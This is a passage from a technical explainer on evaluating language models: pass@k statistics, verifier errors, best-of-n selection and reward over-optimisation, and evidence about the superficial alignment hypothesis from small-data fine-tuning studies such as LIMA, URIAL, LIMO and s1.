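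Suppose the success rates p on a benchmark's problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of (1 − p)^k is then 1/(k + 1), so 1,000 samples leave about 0.1% of the problems unsolved. If every problem had a success rate of 0.5, pass@1 would be the same, but ten samples would be enough to reach 0.1%. Evenly spread rates require a hundred times as many samples because a few problems have rates very close to zero.

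Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. If the density of success rates near zero behaves like C × p^(b − 1), the average failure rate for large k is

∫ (1 − p)^k × C × p^(b − 1) dp ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function. The step uses the fact that (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp) when p is small. A smaller b means more problems near zero and a slower rise. They also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law in k can only arise from a distribution with such a tail.

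The theory accounts for an exception in data on jailbreaking, where people try many variants of a harmful request until a model complies. Most of the models followed a power law, but attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded faster than any power law would predict. All 159 prompts worked on it within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of very hard prompts to slow the rise in the average success rate. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the tail arises partly because benchmark designers aim for a spread of difficulty. The slope of a pass@k curve therefore depends on the choice of problems as well as on the model.

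### Predicting pass@k beyond the samples drawn

The unbiased estimator is undefined when k is larger than n. To estimate pass@k for these larger values, researchers commonly fit a straight line to the measured part of the curve on logarithmic axes and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, find four faults in this method. The points on the curve all come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and their errors differ in size. Some benchmarks do not follow a power law, and those that do may follow it only at values of k beyond the ones measured.

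They instead assume that the success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family of curves between 0 and 1, and choose the parameters that make the observed counts of correct samples most likely. They then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution. They also concentrate sampling on the problems that look hardest, because at k = 1,000 it makes no difference whether an easy problem has a success rate of 0.25 or 0.75. When checked against results from 10,000 actual samples per problem, their predictions were at least as accurate as the earlier methods' in every setting they tested.

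The method assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution, which gives every problem a rate above zero, so the predicted pass@k always approaches 100% as k grows. It can therefore estimate how many samples a rare success will take, but not whether a model can solve a problem at all. This limit could matter for a result from Brown and colleagues, in which none of the eight Pythia models solved a single contest problem in 10,000 attempts.

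### When no sample succeeds

If all n samples fail, the estimator gives 0 for every k up to n, but the true success rate may be higher. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which n failures in a row would happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n. For 256 failures it is 1.16%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's figure of 299 trials for a threshold of 1% follows from the same equation.

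A model with a 1.16% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail 256 times in a row with probability 0.05, and 1,024 times in a row with probability 0.05⁴, or about six in a million. Getting 0 correct answers in 256 samples is therefore compatible with near-certain success within 1,024 samples, and also with a success rate of exactly zero. A model with a success rate of 0.1%, which lies between these two cases, would produce no correct answers in 256 samples 77% of the time, yet would solve the problem within 1,024 samples 64% of the time.

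Pooling problems gives a tighter limit on a model's average success rate, but not on its rate for each problem. If a model fails all 256 attempts on each of 40 problems, the 10,240 failures limit its average success rate on them to about 0.03%. But its rate on one problem could still be 1.16% if its rate on the other 39 were zero. Where more sampling is too expensive, an evaluator can make the problem easier by a known amount. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) does this by revealing part of a solution.

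### Choosing the temperature

The best temperature depends on k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Higher temperatures help when k is large because they give more varied samples, and pass@k counts only whether any of them is correct.

Suppose a solution depends on one choice between two tokens, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.05. At a temperature of 0.2, that probability falls to about one in 2.5 million, so 100 samples will almost certainly miss it. At 0.8 it is 2.5%, and 100 samples have a 92% chance of including the right token at least once. When the model gives the right token a probability of 0.95, the lower temperature is better because it makes an error almost impossible. A long solution has many choices where the model favors the right token, so a low temperature usually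 gives the better single answer. The example assumes no top-p limit, since a top-p of 0.95 would exclude the rare token at both temperatures.

Brown and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5 for formal proofs and 0.6 for word problems and programming contests. For SWE-bench Lite, they compared four temperatures on 50 of the test problems and chose 1.6. An evaluator who uses one temperature for the whole curve may underestimate pass@k at either small or large k.

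### Lucky guesses and faulty checks

A pass@k score depends on the verifier accepting only valid solutions. In mathematics, the verifier usually checks only the final answer, so a model can reason wrongly and still be marked correct. One such sample barely changes pass@1, but at large k it is enough to count the problem as solved.

The effect depends on how many answers are possible. A guesser who picks evenly among m answers has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − 1/m)^k. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in an unrelated paper also called *Beyond Pass@k*, used probability problems whose test answers took only 30 different values. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they started training from, solved every problem with 8,192 samples. But guessing among the 30 values would reach 89% with 64 samples and over 99.9% with 256, so a perfect score at 8,192 is no evidence of skill. On AIME, where answers are whole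 numbers from 0 to 999, blind guessing reaches 23% with 256 samples and 64% with 1,024.

These figures are only a rough guide because real models do not spread their guesses evenly across the possible answers. Drawing more samples does not help if a model keeps repeating the same wrong answer. A model that often answers with small whole numbers will be right more often than chance on problems that have such answers.

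They do suggest a way to set an upper limit on k. If g is the probability that a single guess is correct, the chance of solving a problem by guessing alone stays below 5% as long as k is below ln(0.95)/ln(1 − g). That allows about 51 samples on AIME and only one on the probability problems. An evaluator can estimate g by marking the samples for each problem against the answers to other problems. This estimate accounts for habits such as a preference for small numbers, but not for educated guesses, where a model has worked out part of a problem and picks among the few remaining answers.

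The most direct check is to read the reasoning. Brown and colleagues examined 105 correct samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and found valid reasoning in 96. Even for problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 samples had valid reasoning, and three of the other four involved an error in the answer key. Yue and colleagues checked whether each problem had at least one correct chain of thought, which is closer to what pass@k is supposed to measure. Among the GSM8K problems that their base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 of 25 did. On AIME 2024, 5 of 6 did, excluding one ambiguous case. Wen and colleagues' metric, CoT-Pass@k, counts a sample only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct.

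Together, these checks make it unlikely that guessing explains most of the rare successes of 7- or 8-billion-parameter models on GSM8K, but they do not cover much weaker models. Brown and colleagues did not read Pythia-160M's solutions on MATH, so it is unclear how much of its 57% score came from guessing. They suggest that the Pythia models failed every programming contest problem because they were trained on less code. But guessing would also produce success on short numerical answers and total failure on unit tests.

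Unit tests are much harder to pass by accident, so Yue and colleagues regard pass@k as reliable for code. But the tests can be faulty. Brown and colleagues found that 34 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite (11.3%) had tests that could give different results for the same solution. If a wrong solution passes such a test 1% of the time, 250 wrong attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one false success. Brown and colleagues reduced this risk by running each of these tests 11 times and taking the majority result, and their findings were similar when they excluded the affected problems. In the programming contest set, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct.

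Errors in an answer key can reverse a comparison between two models. One GSM8K problem asks for a man's average loss over three horse races. The correct answer is $3.50, but the key lists $3. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never answered $3 in 10,000 samples, so it failed the problem. The smaller 8B model answered $3 several times and received credit.

### Reporting each problem beside the average

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model sometimes solves many problems or reliably solves a few. Dragoi and colleagues compare two hypothetical models. Model A has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while Model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but as the number of samples grows, A's pass@k approaches 100% while B's stays at 50%.

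To make such differences visible, they propose Cover@τ, the share of problems a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. At τ = 0.2, A scores 100% and B scores 50%. At τ = 0.8, A scores 0% and B still scores 50%. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k − 1). For k = 256, 92% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.01. A score at large k therefore provides very little information about reliability, because it depends almost entirely on whether a model succeeds more than once in a few hundred attempts.

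The choice of measure can change which model looks better. Dragoi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At large k, the original model overtook the trained ones on a version of the probability problems that differed from the training set. Its coverage dropped sharply once they required a success rate of 2.5%. With 30 possible answers, random guessing would succeed about 3.3% of the time, so much of the original model's advantage may have been luck.

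However, a threshold does not always separate luck from skill. If a model writes a valid formal proof once in 500 attempts, it has solved a difficult problem, but Cover@0.01 gives it no credit. A measure that requires reliability will also tend to favour the trained model, because reinforcement learning aims to make success more reliable. Publishing n and c for every problem avoids having to choose between pass@k and Cover@τ, because readers can calculate either one. They can also see how many problems had no correct samples and check whether two models with the same average solve the same problems.

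### What a high score demonstrates

Yue and colleagues treat pass@k at large k as the boundary of a model's reasoning ability. They acknowledge that random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, but argue that this doesn't matter at values such as 128 or 1,024, where their base models already succeeded. Their argument is persuasive when the solution is long and the check is strict. Random tokens would not produce a working 50-line program in 1,000 attempts, so a model that succeeds must have given the program a far higher probability than chance would. The argument is weak for AIME problems because their answers are integers from 0 to 999, so a program that prints each integer in turn would also solve every problem within 1,000 attempts.

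Even when the successes are real, pass@k reflects usable performance only if someone can recognise them. Chen and colleagues describe it as letting an oracle that knows the unit tests choose the best of k samples. Brown and colleagues likewise distinguish coverage from precision, the ability to identify the correct samples. When a proof checker can verify the samples, usable performance rises with coverage. Word problems have no such tool, and common ways of choosing an answer achieve accuracy well below coverage. The 40 points that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct gained on SWE-bench Lite are an elicitation gap given 250 attempts and access to the benchmark's own tests, but a programmer fixing a new bug would not have such tests.

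Even when a pass@k curve flattens below 100%, the model's capability can exceed that level. Brown and colleagues sampled every attempt at a problem independently, with the same prompt and settings. They expect that more varied prompts, feedback from running the code, or access to earlier attempts would raise coverage. With feedback or access to earlier attempts, the attempts would no longer be independent, so an evaluator could not predict coverage from single-sample success rates and would have to measure it by running the whole procedure many times.

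## Picking one answer: best-of-n and its limits

A user usually needs one answer rather than a batch of samples. Best-of-n supplies it by drawing n samples, scoring each one and returning the sample with the highest score. For a single problem, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the chance of success as a product:

P(success) = P(a correct sample exists) × P(it is selected, given that one exists)

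Best-of-n succeeds when at least one of the n samples is correct and the selector picks a correct one. Pass@n is the fraction of problems that meet the first condition, so it is a ceiling on best-of-n accuracy, reached only if the selector never makes a mistake. Accuracy can fall far below this ceiling. On the MATH problems where Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 98% coverage (pass@n), the accuracy of a majority vote over its samples stays near 43%.

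### Four ways to choose

| Selector | What it returns | Accuracy with very many samples |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect verifier | Any sample that passes | The share of problems the model can solve at all |
| Reward model | The sample with the highest score | Depends on which answers get extreme scores |
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | The share of problems where the right answer is the most common one |
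| The model's own likelihood | The sample the model finds most probable | The share of problems where the single most probable text is right |

A proof checker comes closest to a perfect verifier, but Gupta and Joshi point out that it certifies only the formal statement, which may not match the intended problem. A verifier that sometimes rejects correct answers can still reach the ceiling if it never accepts a wrong one, because the user can keep sampling until an answer passes.

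Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, needs no second model. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and its most common mistake 20% of the time, with the remaining answers scattered. With enough samples, the right answer almost always wins the vote, even though most samples are wrong. If the two percentages are swapped, the mistake almost always wins. Voting therefore cannot pick out the rare correct answers that raise pass@k at large k. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) notes that a strong verifier can find them. Voting also requires checking whether two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and hard for programs or proofs.

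To select by likelihood, a program adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each sample and returns the sample with the highest total. This favours short answers, because every extra token lowers the total. Dividing by the length reduces that bias, but each sample is still scored separately, so an answer gets no credit for being reachable in many ways. Suppose a model can reach the right answer through 40 different solutions, each with probability 0.01, while one stock phrase with probability 0.03 leads to a wrong answer. The right answer has a total probability of 0.4 and would do well in a vote, but likelihood selection ranks the stock phrase above every correct solution. For a base model, likelihood also measures how typical a text is, which is only loosely related to whether it is correct. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, allow for scorers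 derived from the sampled model itself, but their main experiments use separately trained reward models.

### The ceiling set by false positives

Most verifiers accept some wrong answers. Let p be the probability that a sample is correct, t the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If a program draws n samples and returns a random accepted one, or nothing when the verifier accepts none, Iyengar proves that

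P(success) = [tp / (tp + f(1 − p))] × [1 − (1 − tp − f(1 − p))ⁿ]

The first bracket is precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it does not depend on n. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the n answers, and it approaches 1 as n grows.

Suppose 2% of samples are correct, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 samples, it accepts on average 20 correct answers and 49 wrong ones, so a random accepted answer is correct 20/69 = 29% of the time, however many samples are drawn. Picking an accepted answer at random succeeds 15% of the time with 10 samples, compared with a pass@10 of 18%, and 29% of the time with 100 samples, compared with a pass@100 of 87%.

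The ceiling falls further when correct answers are rarer. If only one sample in 1,000 is correct, the same verifier's precision is 2%. This is a serious problem for base models, because much of their gain in pass@k at large k comes from problems with success rates this low. Even at a success rate of 2%, a verifier would have to accept fewer than 0.23% of wrong answers to reach 90% precision.

Gupta and Joshi collect error rates that are often far higher. On MATH-500, one language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. At a success rate of 2%, those error rates give a precision of 5%. A reward model used as a verifier, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, which would give a precision of 38% at the same success rate. The wrong answers it was tested on were artificially corrupted solutions, which may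 have been easier to spot. Still, when correct answers are rare, a strict verifier that rejects many of them can be much better than a lenient one if the user can generate more samples.

Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined verdicts from eight language models on answers to MATH-500 and found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Using the majority verdict from nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of the verdict from one call, changed the success rate by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change added 4.8 points with 64 samples.

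Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had already measured this ceiling for code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used HumanEval's original unit tests as the verifier, and the larger HumanEval+ test suite to judge whether programs were actually correct. For many of the weaker models, even unlimited attempts could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, because too many of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong. For example, one task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program turned decimals into integers, but it passed because the original tests contained only integers.

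They also accounted for the harm of returning a wrong program. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they tested, even ignoring the computation used. Easy problems produce a passing program within a few attempts, so later passes come mostly from hard problems, where a passing program is more often wrong. These models are old, and the best number of attempts will differ for newer ones. The ceiling follows from the formula and applies to any model whose verifier accepts wrong answers.

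Iyengar later found that HumanEval's tests accept a larger share of wrong programs from stronger models. In a comparison of 17 models, the tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% from GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' comparison of weak and strong models, which concerns the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its errors. Only 3% of its accepted programs are then wrong. If a weak model is right 5% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its errors, 22% of its accepted programs are wrong. An evaluator should therefore measure a verifier's error rates on samples from the model under test.

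### When more samples lower accuracy

A reward model, usually trained on people's preferences between answers, gives each answer a numerical score, and best-of-n returns the answer with the highest score. As n grows, the samples include more answers that score well because the reward model misjudges them. If best-of-n picks those answers often enough, accuracy falls while the chosen answers' scores keep rising. This effect is known as reward over-optimisation or reward hacking.

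Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a race between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). The mean matters most when n is small, and the spread matters most when n is large. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread, the wrong ones catch up near

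n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average and the standard deviations are 1.0 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones. The crossover comes at about 260 samples. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.4, it comes at about 23. The formula leaves out how many answers of each kind the model produces. When a base model is rarely right, wrong answers get many more chances at an extreme score and catch up sooner.

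To see whether real scores behave this way, Yano and colleagues applied six reward models to Brown and colleagues' sets of 10,000 samples per problem. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had a wider spread. The gap between best-of-n and pass@n often grew with n, and in some settings best-of-n accuracy eventually fell.

Whether this happens depends largely on the quality of the reward model. Huang and colleagues used four reward models to choose among 8,192 samples from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with Phi-3-Mini's ordinary samples.

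| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +15.4% |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +41.7% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +21.7% |

An evaluator who used only OASST on GSM8K could conclude that sampling does not help this model. The reward model's size is also an unreliable guide, since the 3-billion-parameter reward model did much better on MATH than the 7-billion-parameter one.

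Huang and colleagues also bound how far best-of-n can fall short of a good selector. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

C/n + √(n × ε²)

where C is large when the model rarely produces good answers and ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the model's samples. The first term shrinks with more samples and the second grows, so the n that minimises the bound is finite. They prove that the growth in the second term can really occur, but only in the worst case. Three of the four reward models in the table still improved GSM8K accuracy at 8,192 samples.

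Their alternative, which limits how strongly a high score can favour an unusual answer, changed the OASST result on GSM8K from −5.6% to +0.9%. In many other cases, the difference from best-of-n was not statistically significant. They suspect that on tasks with right and wrong answers, best-of-n is already close to the best that a given reward model allows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports that best-of-n improves and then declines on GSM8K, while another cautious method improves steadily.

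Whether best-of-n is optimal also depends on the measure. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) use win rate, which compares outputs in pairs, instead of average quality. They prove that earlier alternatives to best-of-n are suboptimal by that measure. But best-of-n is still open to reward hacking, and they propose a variant that removes this problem. Accuracy is the more useful measure for problems with checkable answers.

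### How far selection can move the model

A selector can only return an answer that the model produced. If an output has probability q in one sample, the chance that it appears among n samples is at most nq, so best-of-256 can make it at most 256 times more likely. An output with a probability of one in a million would still be returned less than 0.03% of the time.

Researchers usually measure the overall shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output that best-of-n returns, they take the logarithm of its probability under best-of-n divided by its probability under the original model, and then average these logarithms. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that

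KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived by replacing each sample's score with its percentile u, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n percentiles has density n × u^(n − 1), compared with a density of 1 for a single sample. Averaged over the distribution of the highest percentile, the logarithm of that ratio is log n + (n − 1) × E[log u]. Since E[log u] = −1/n under that distribution, the result is log n − (n − 1)/n.

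Natural logarithms give the bound in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. For n = 64, the bound is 4.16 − 0.98 = 3.17 nats, or 4.6 bits. For n = 256, it is 5.55 − 1.00 = 4.55 nats, or 6.6 bits, so four times as many samples add only 2 bits.

Several earlier papers treated the expression as exact. Beirami and colleagues show that it is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice. If no output has a probability above δ and no two outputs have the same score, the true KL is at most 2n(n − 1)δ below the bound. If δ is one in a million, the difference is at most 0.008 nats for n = 64 and 0.13 nats for n = 256. Long chains of thought can meet this condition, but one-word answers generally do not.

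The bound is loose when the top-scoring output is already common. If a model has two equally likely outputs, best-of-n returns the better one almost every time as n grows, and the KL approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 4.55 nats at n = 256. Tied scores also reduce the KL. If a perfect verifier only accepts or rejects answers, and best-of-n picks at random among the accepted ones, the KL for a model with a 2% success rate is 3.86 nats at n = 256.

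The KL divergence measures how far the outputs shift, not whether they become more accurate. A reward model that scores well-written wrong answers higher can shift the outputs as far as one that scores correct answers higher.

### Which number to report

Pass@k is the right measure for a user with a reliable checker, provided the checker is practical to run k times and wrong attempts do no harm. Such users include a mathematician with a proof checker and an attacker who can try each exploit on a private copy of the target software. An evaluation that used a weak reward model to choose one exploit would understate the risk from that attacker.

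When a system must return one answer and has no reliable checker, the evaluator should report best-of-n accuracy with a selector that will be available in use. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) treats this accuracy as a direct measure of how well the system performs the task. As with prompts, the evaluator should choose the selector and n using separate problems drawn from the same kind of task. In Iyengar's comparison, picking the answer with the highest combined score from many verifiers reached 86–93% on MATH-500, against about 81% for judges that accept or reject. On GPQA, the same method reached only about 43%, less than a single judge call.

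Both numbers can come from the same samples. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) notes that best-of-n has its own unbiased estimator. The evaluator ranks N samples from the lowest score to the highest. The sample in position i has the top score in a random group of n with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

and the estimate is the sum of these probabilities over the correct samples. Suppose there are four samples and the ones in positions 2 and 4 are correct. For n = 2, the estimate is 1/6 + 3/6, or 67%, while pass@2 is 83%. The 16-point difference is what a perfect selector would add without any change to the model.

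## Fine-tuning on little data and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Unlike best-of-n sampling, fine-tuning changes the model, so a kind of answer it rarely gave can become typical. If a thousand examples are enough to make a base model follow instructions or solve competition problems, it probably had most of the ability already.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) generalized this inference into what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, the later training that makes the model an assistant, teaches it which of the many formats it has seen to use with people. If so, a rather small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

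### Chat assistants from a thousand examples

To test the idea, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and responses. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves in a uniform assistant style, and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five other assistants on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude and 58% with Google's Bard. LIMA tended to beat a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

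When Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers, ChatGPT's ratings of its responses stayed level. But adding 30 multi-turn conversations to LIMA's 1,000 examples raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45.2% to 76.1%, and so few conversations could hardly have taught the model to converse from scratch.

The human study doesn't measure an elicitation gap, though, because its five competitors didn't include plain LLaMA with a good prompt. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They first had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 prompts. For each token in the answers, they gave the base model the same preceding text and recorded where it ranked the chat model's choice. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of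 the time. The exceptions were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the openings of safety disclaimers, and they were most common near the start of an answer.

If tuning mainly changes how an answer begins, a prompt might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed 1,011-token prompt containing general instructions and three sample answers in the style of an assistant. OpenAI models scored the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a plain template and 4.33 with URIAL, while the chat version averaged 4.47, so the prompt closed 91% of the gap. When the sample answers lacked the assistant style, the average was only 3.18. With URIAL, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B scored higher than their tuned versions.

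The token counts make the two models look more alike than they are. The base model ranked each token after reading the chat model's preceding words, which are a strong hint. Even with that hint, about 16 tokens in a 200-token answer would fall outside the base model's top three, and any one of them might decide whether the answer is right. Lin and colleagues note that mathematics, coding and agent tasks may still need tuning.

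Both studies are dated, since they tested 2023 chat assistants built on base models that newer ones have long surpassed. Their judges could reward style as well as substance. The finding about tokens has held up better. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) still cites work showing that the changes from fine-tuning concentrate in early tokens and stylistic markers.

### Where style and accuracy part

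*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) directly tested whether the judges were rewarding style. It fine-tuned the Llama-3-8B base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 word problems from GSM8K. The LIMA-tuned model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test and the GSM8K-tuned model solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using LIMA's judging prompt, preferred the LIMA-tuned model's answers on 84.4% of the problems and the GSM8K-tuned model's on 0.24%. On questions that require combining two facts, the judge did prefer the more accurate model, so this kind of scoring does not always fail, but it cannot establish that a skill has been elicited.

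Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate superficial from deep knowledge inside the model. They define superficial knowledge as what a model can gain by restyling its tokens, and deep knowledge as its grasp of how tokens relate to one another. To isolate the superficial part, they froze every layer of a Llama 2 base model except the last, which converts the model's internal state into token probabilities. They trained that layer to match the chat version's probabilities.

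| Test | Base model | Last layer retrained | Chat model | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 53% |
| GSM8K, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 62% |
| TruthfulQA, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% | 94% |
| TruthfulQA, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% | 67% |

Across both model sizes, the new layer recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers. It recovered all of the gain on toxic language and harmful requests. In a bakery problem that illustrates the shortfall, the retrained model set out the steps neatly and found the three subtotals. It then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894, while the chat model got the correct total, $694.

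Chen and colleagues also ran the URIAL prompt on GSM8K. On the 7B model, it recovered 6% of the gap in accuracy, whereas Lin and colleagues had found that it recovered 91% of the gap in judges' scores for the same pair of models. Whether a prompt or a small dataset recovers most of the effect of tuning therefore depends heavily on what the evaluator scores.

The distinction between superficial and deep differs from the one between elicited and taught. The last layer of Llama-2-7B has about 131 million parameters and learned from the chat model's full token probabilities, so it may have picked up more than style. Conversely, the missing 42% in mathematics need not be new skill, because the base model may have had some of it in earlier layers, where no change to the last layer could elicit it.

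### Reasoning from about a thousand traces

In early 2025, two papers applied the idea to competition mathematics. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) each fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on a small set of difficult problems with long written solutions, or traces. Because Alibaba had already trained the starting model to follow instructions, neither experiment measures what a base model can do.

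| | LIMO | s1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 817 | 1,000 |
| Source of the traces | People, DeepSeek-R1 and other models | Google's Gemini Flash Thinking |
| AIME 2024 | 16.5% → 57.1% | 26.7% → 50.0% |
| MATH-500 | 79.4% → 94.8% | 84.0% → 92.6% |
| GPQA | 48.0% → 66.7% | 49.0% → 56.6% |

The same starting model scores 16.5% on AIME in one column and 26.7% in the other, a difference of about three of the 30 problems. Ye and colleagues averaged 16 samples per problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues decoded greedily once, so the two gains are not directly comparable. Muennighoff and colleagues also reached 56.7% with budget forcing, a decoding method that either cuts the reasoning off at a limit or extends it by appending "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop.

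Both groups credit pre-training. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen large amounts of reasoning in pre-training, which fine-tuning merely activated, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes the ability as latent in the pre-trained weights. Ye and colleagues tested this by training an older model of the same size and architecture, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It reached 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH-500, which shows that the examples were not enough on their own.

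The comparison doesn't show what the newer model had that the older one lacked. Ye and colleagues point to better mathematical and code data. Qwen2.5 may also have been trained on some of the test problems, as the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B apparently was. Alibaba's instruction training also differed between the two generations.

A further explanation is the teacher model, Gemini Flash Thinking, which generated the traces s1 was trained on. It scored 60.0% on AIME 2024, so s1, before budget forcing, had closed 70% of the gap to its teacher. The quality of the traces mattered too. When Ye and colleagues trained on better and worse solutions to the same 500 problems, the best set beat the worst by about 15 points on AIME. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) records that Muennighoff's team replaced the Gemini traces with ones from DeepSeek-R1 for a later version, s1.1. The team describes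 that version as better.

The teacher probably supplied a way of working more than mathematical facts. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the s1 solutions correct, yet training on them raised every score. Ye and colleagues also found that models trained on better traces wrote longer answers and used words such as "wait" and "maybe" more often as they checked themselves.

Careful selection may have contributed, but the evidence conflicts. The s1 model scored 50.0% on AIME after training on 1,000 selected examples and 36.7% after training on 1,000 random ones from the same pool, but the gap on MATH-500 was smaller, at 93.0% against 90.6%. Training on all 59,000 examples in the pool gave 53.3% on AIME and 92.8% on MATH-500. Ye and colleagues report that training on LIMO's 817 examples gave better results than training on 114,000 from the OpenThoughts dataset. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025)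 found the reverse with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which averaged 68.8% over four benchmarks after training on OpenThoughts data and 61.6% after training on LIMO's.

The number of examples also understates the work that went into selecting them. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and used several strong models to find the ones that were hard enough, so the remaining 817 carry information from that filtering.

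Muennighoff and colleagues found that majority voting over as many as 64 answers from the starting model did not match the trained model. Voting misses correct answers that are rare, so the starting model's pass@64 would have been a better test of whether the skill was new.

### Reinforcement learning on one problem

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with RLVR on a single problem. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached with about 1,200 problems. The teacher explanation does not apply, because the model trained on its own attempts and the only outside information was the problem's correct answer. That one number cannot contain methods for geometry and probability, so those must have come from the model.

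The low starting score accounts for much of the gain, since the model reached 61.8% before this training when Liu and colleagues prompted it with only the problem. Wang and colleagues estimate that correcting the output format explains all but 8.6 points of the 37.6-point gain. The remainder could come from better reasoning or from problems Qwen had memorised, and training with random rewards also raised the score of a larger model in the same family. The result is strong evidence that much of the performance could be elicited with little training, but much weaker evidence that training on one problem improved the model's mathematical ability.

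### Objections: more data keeps helping

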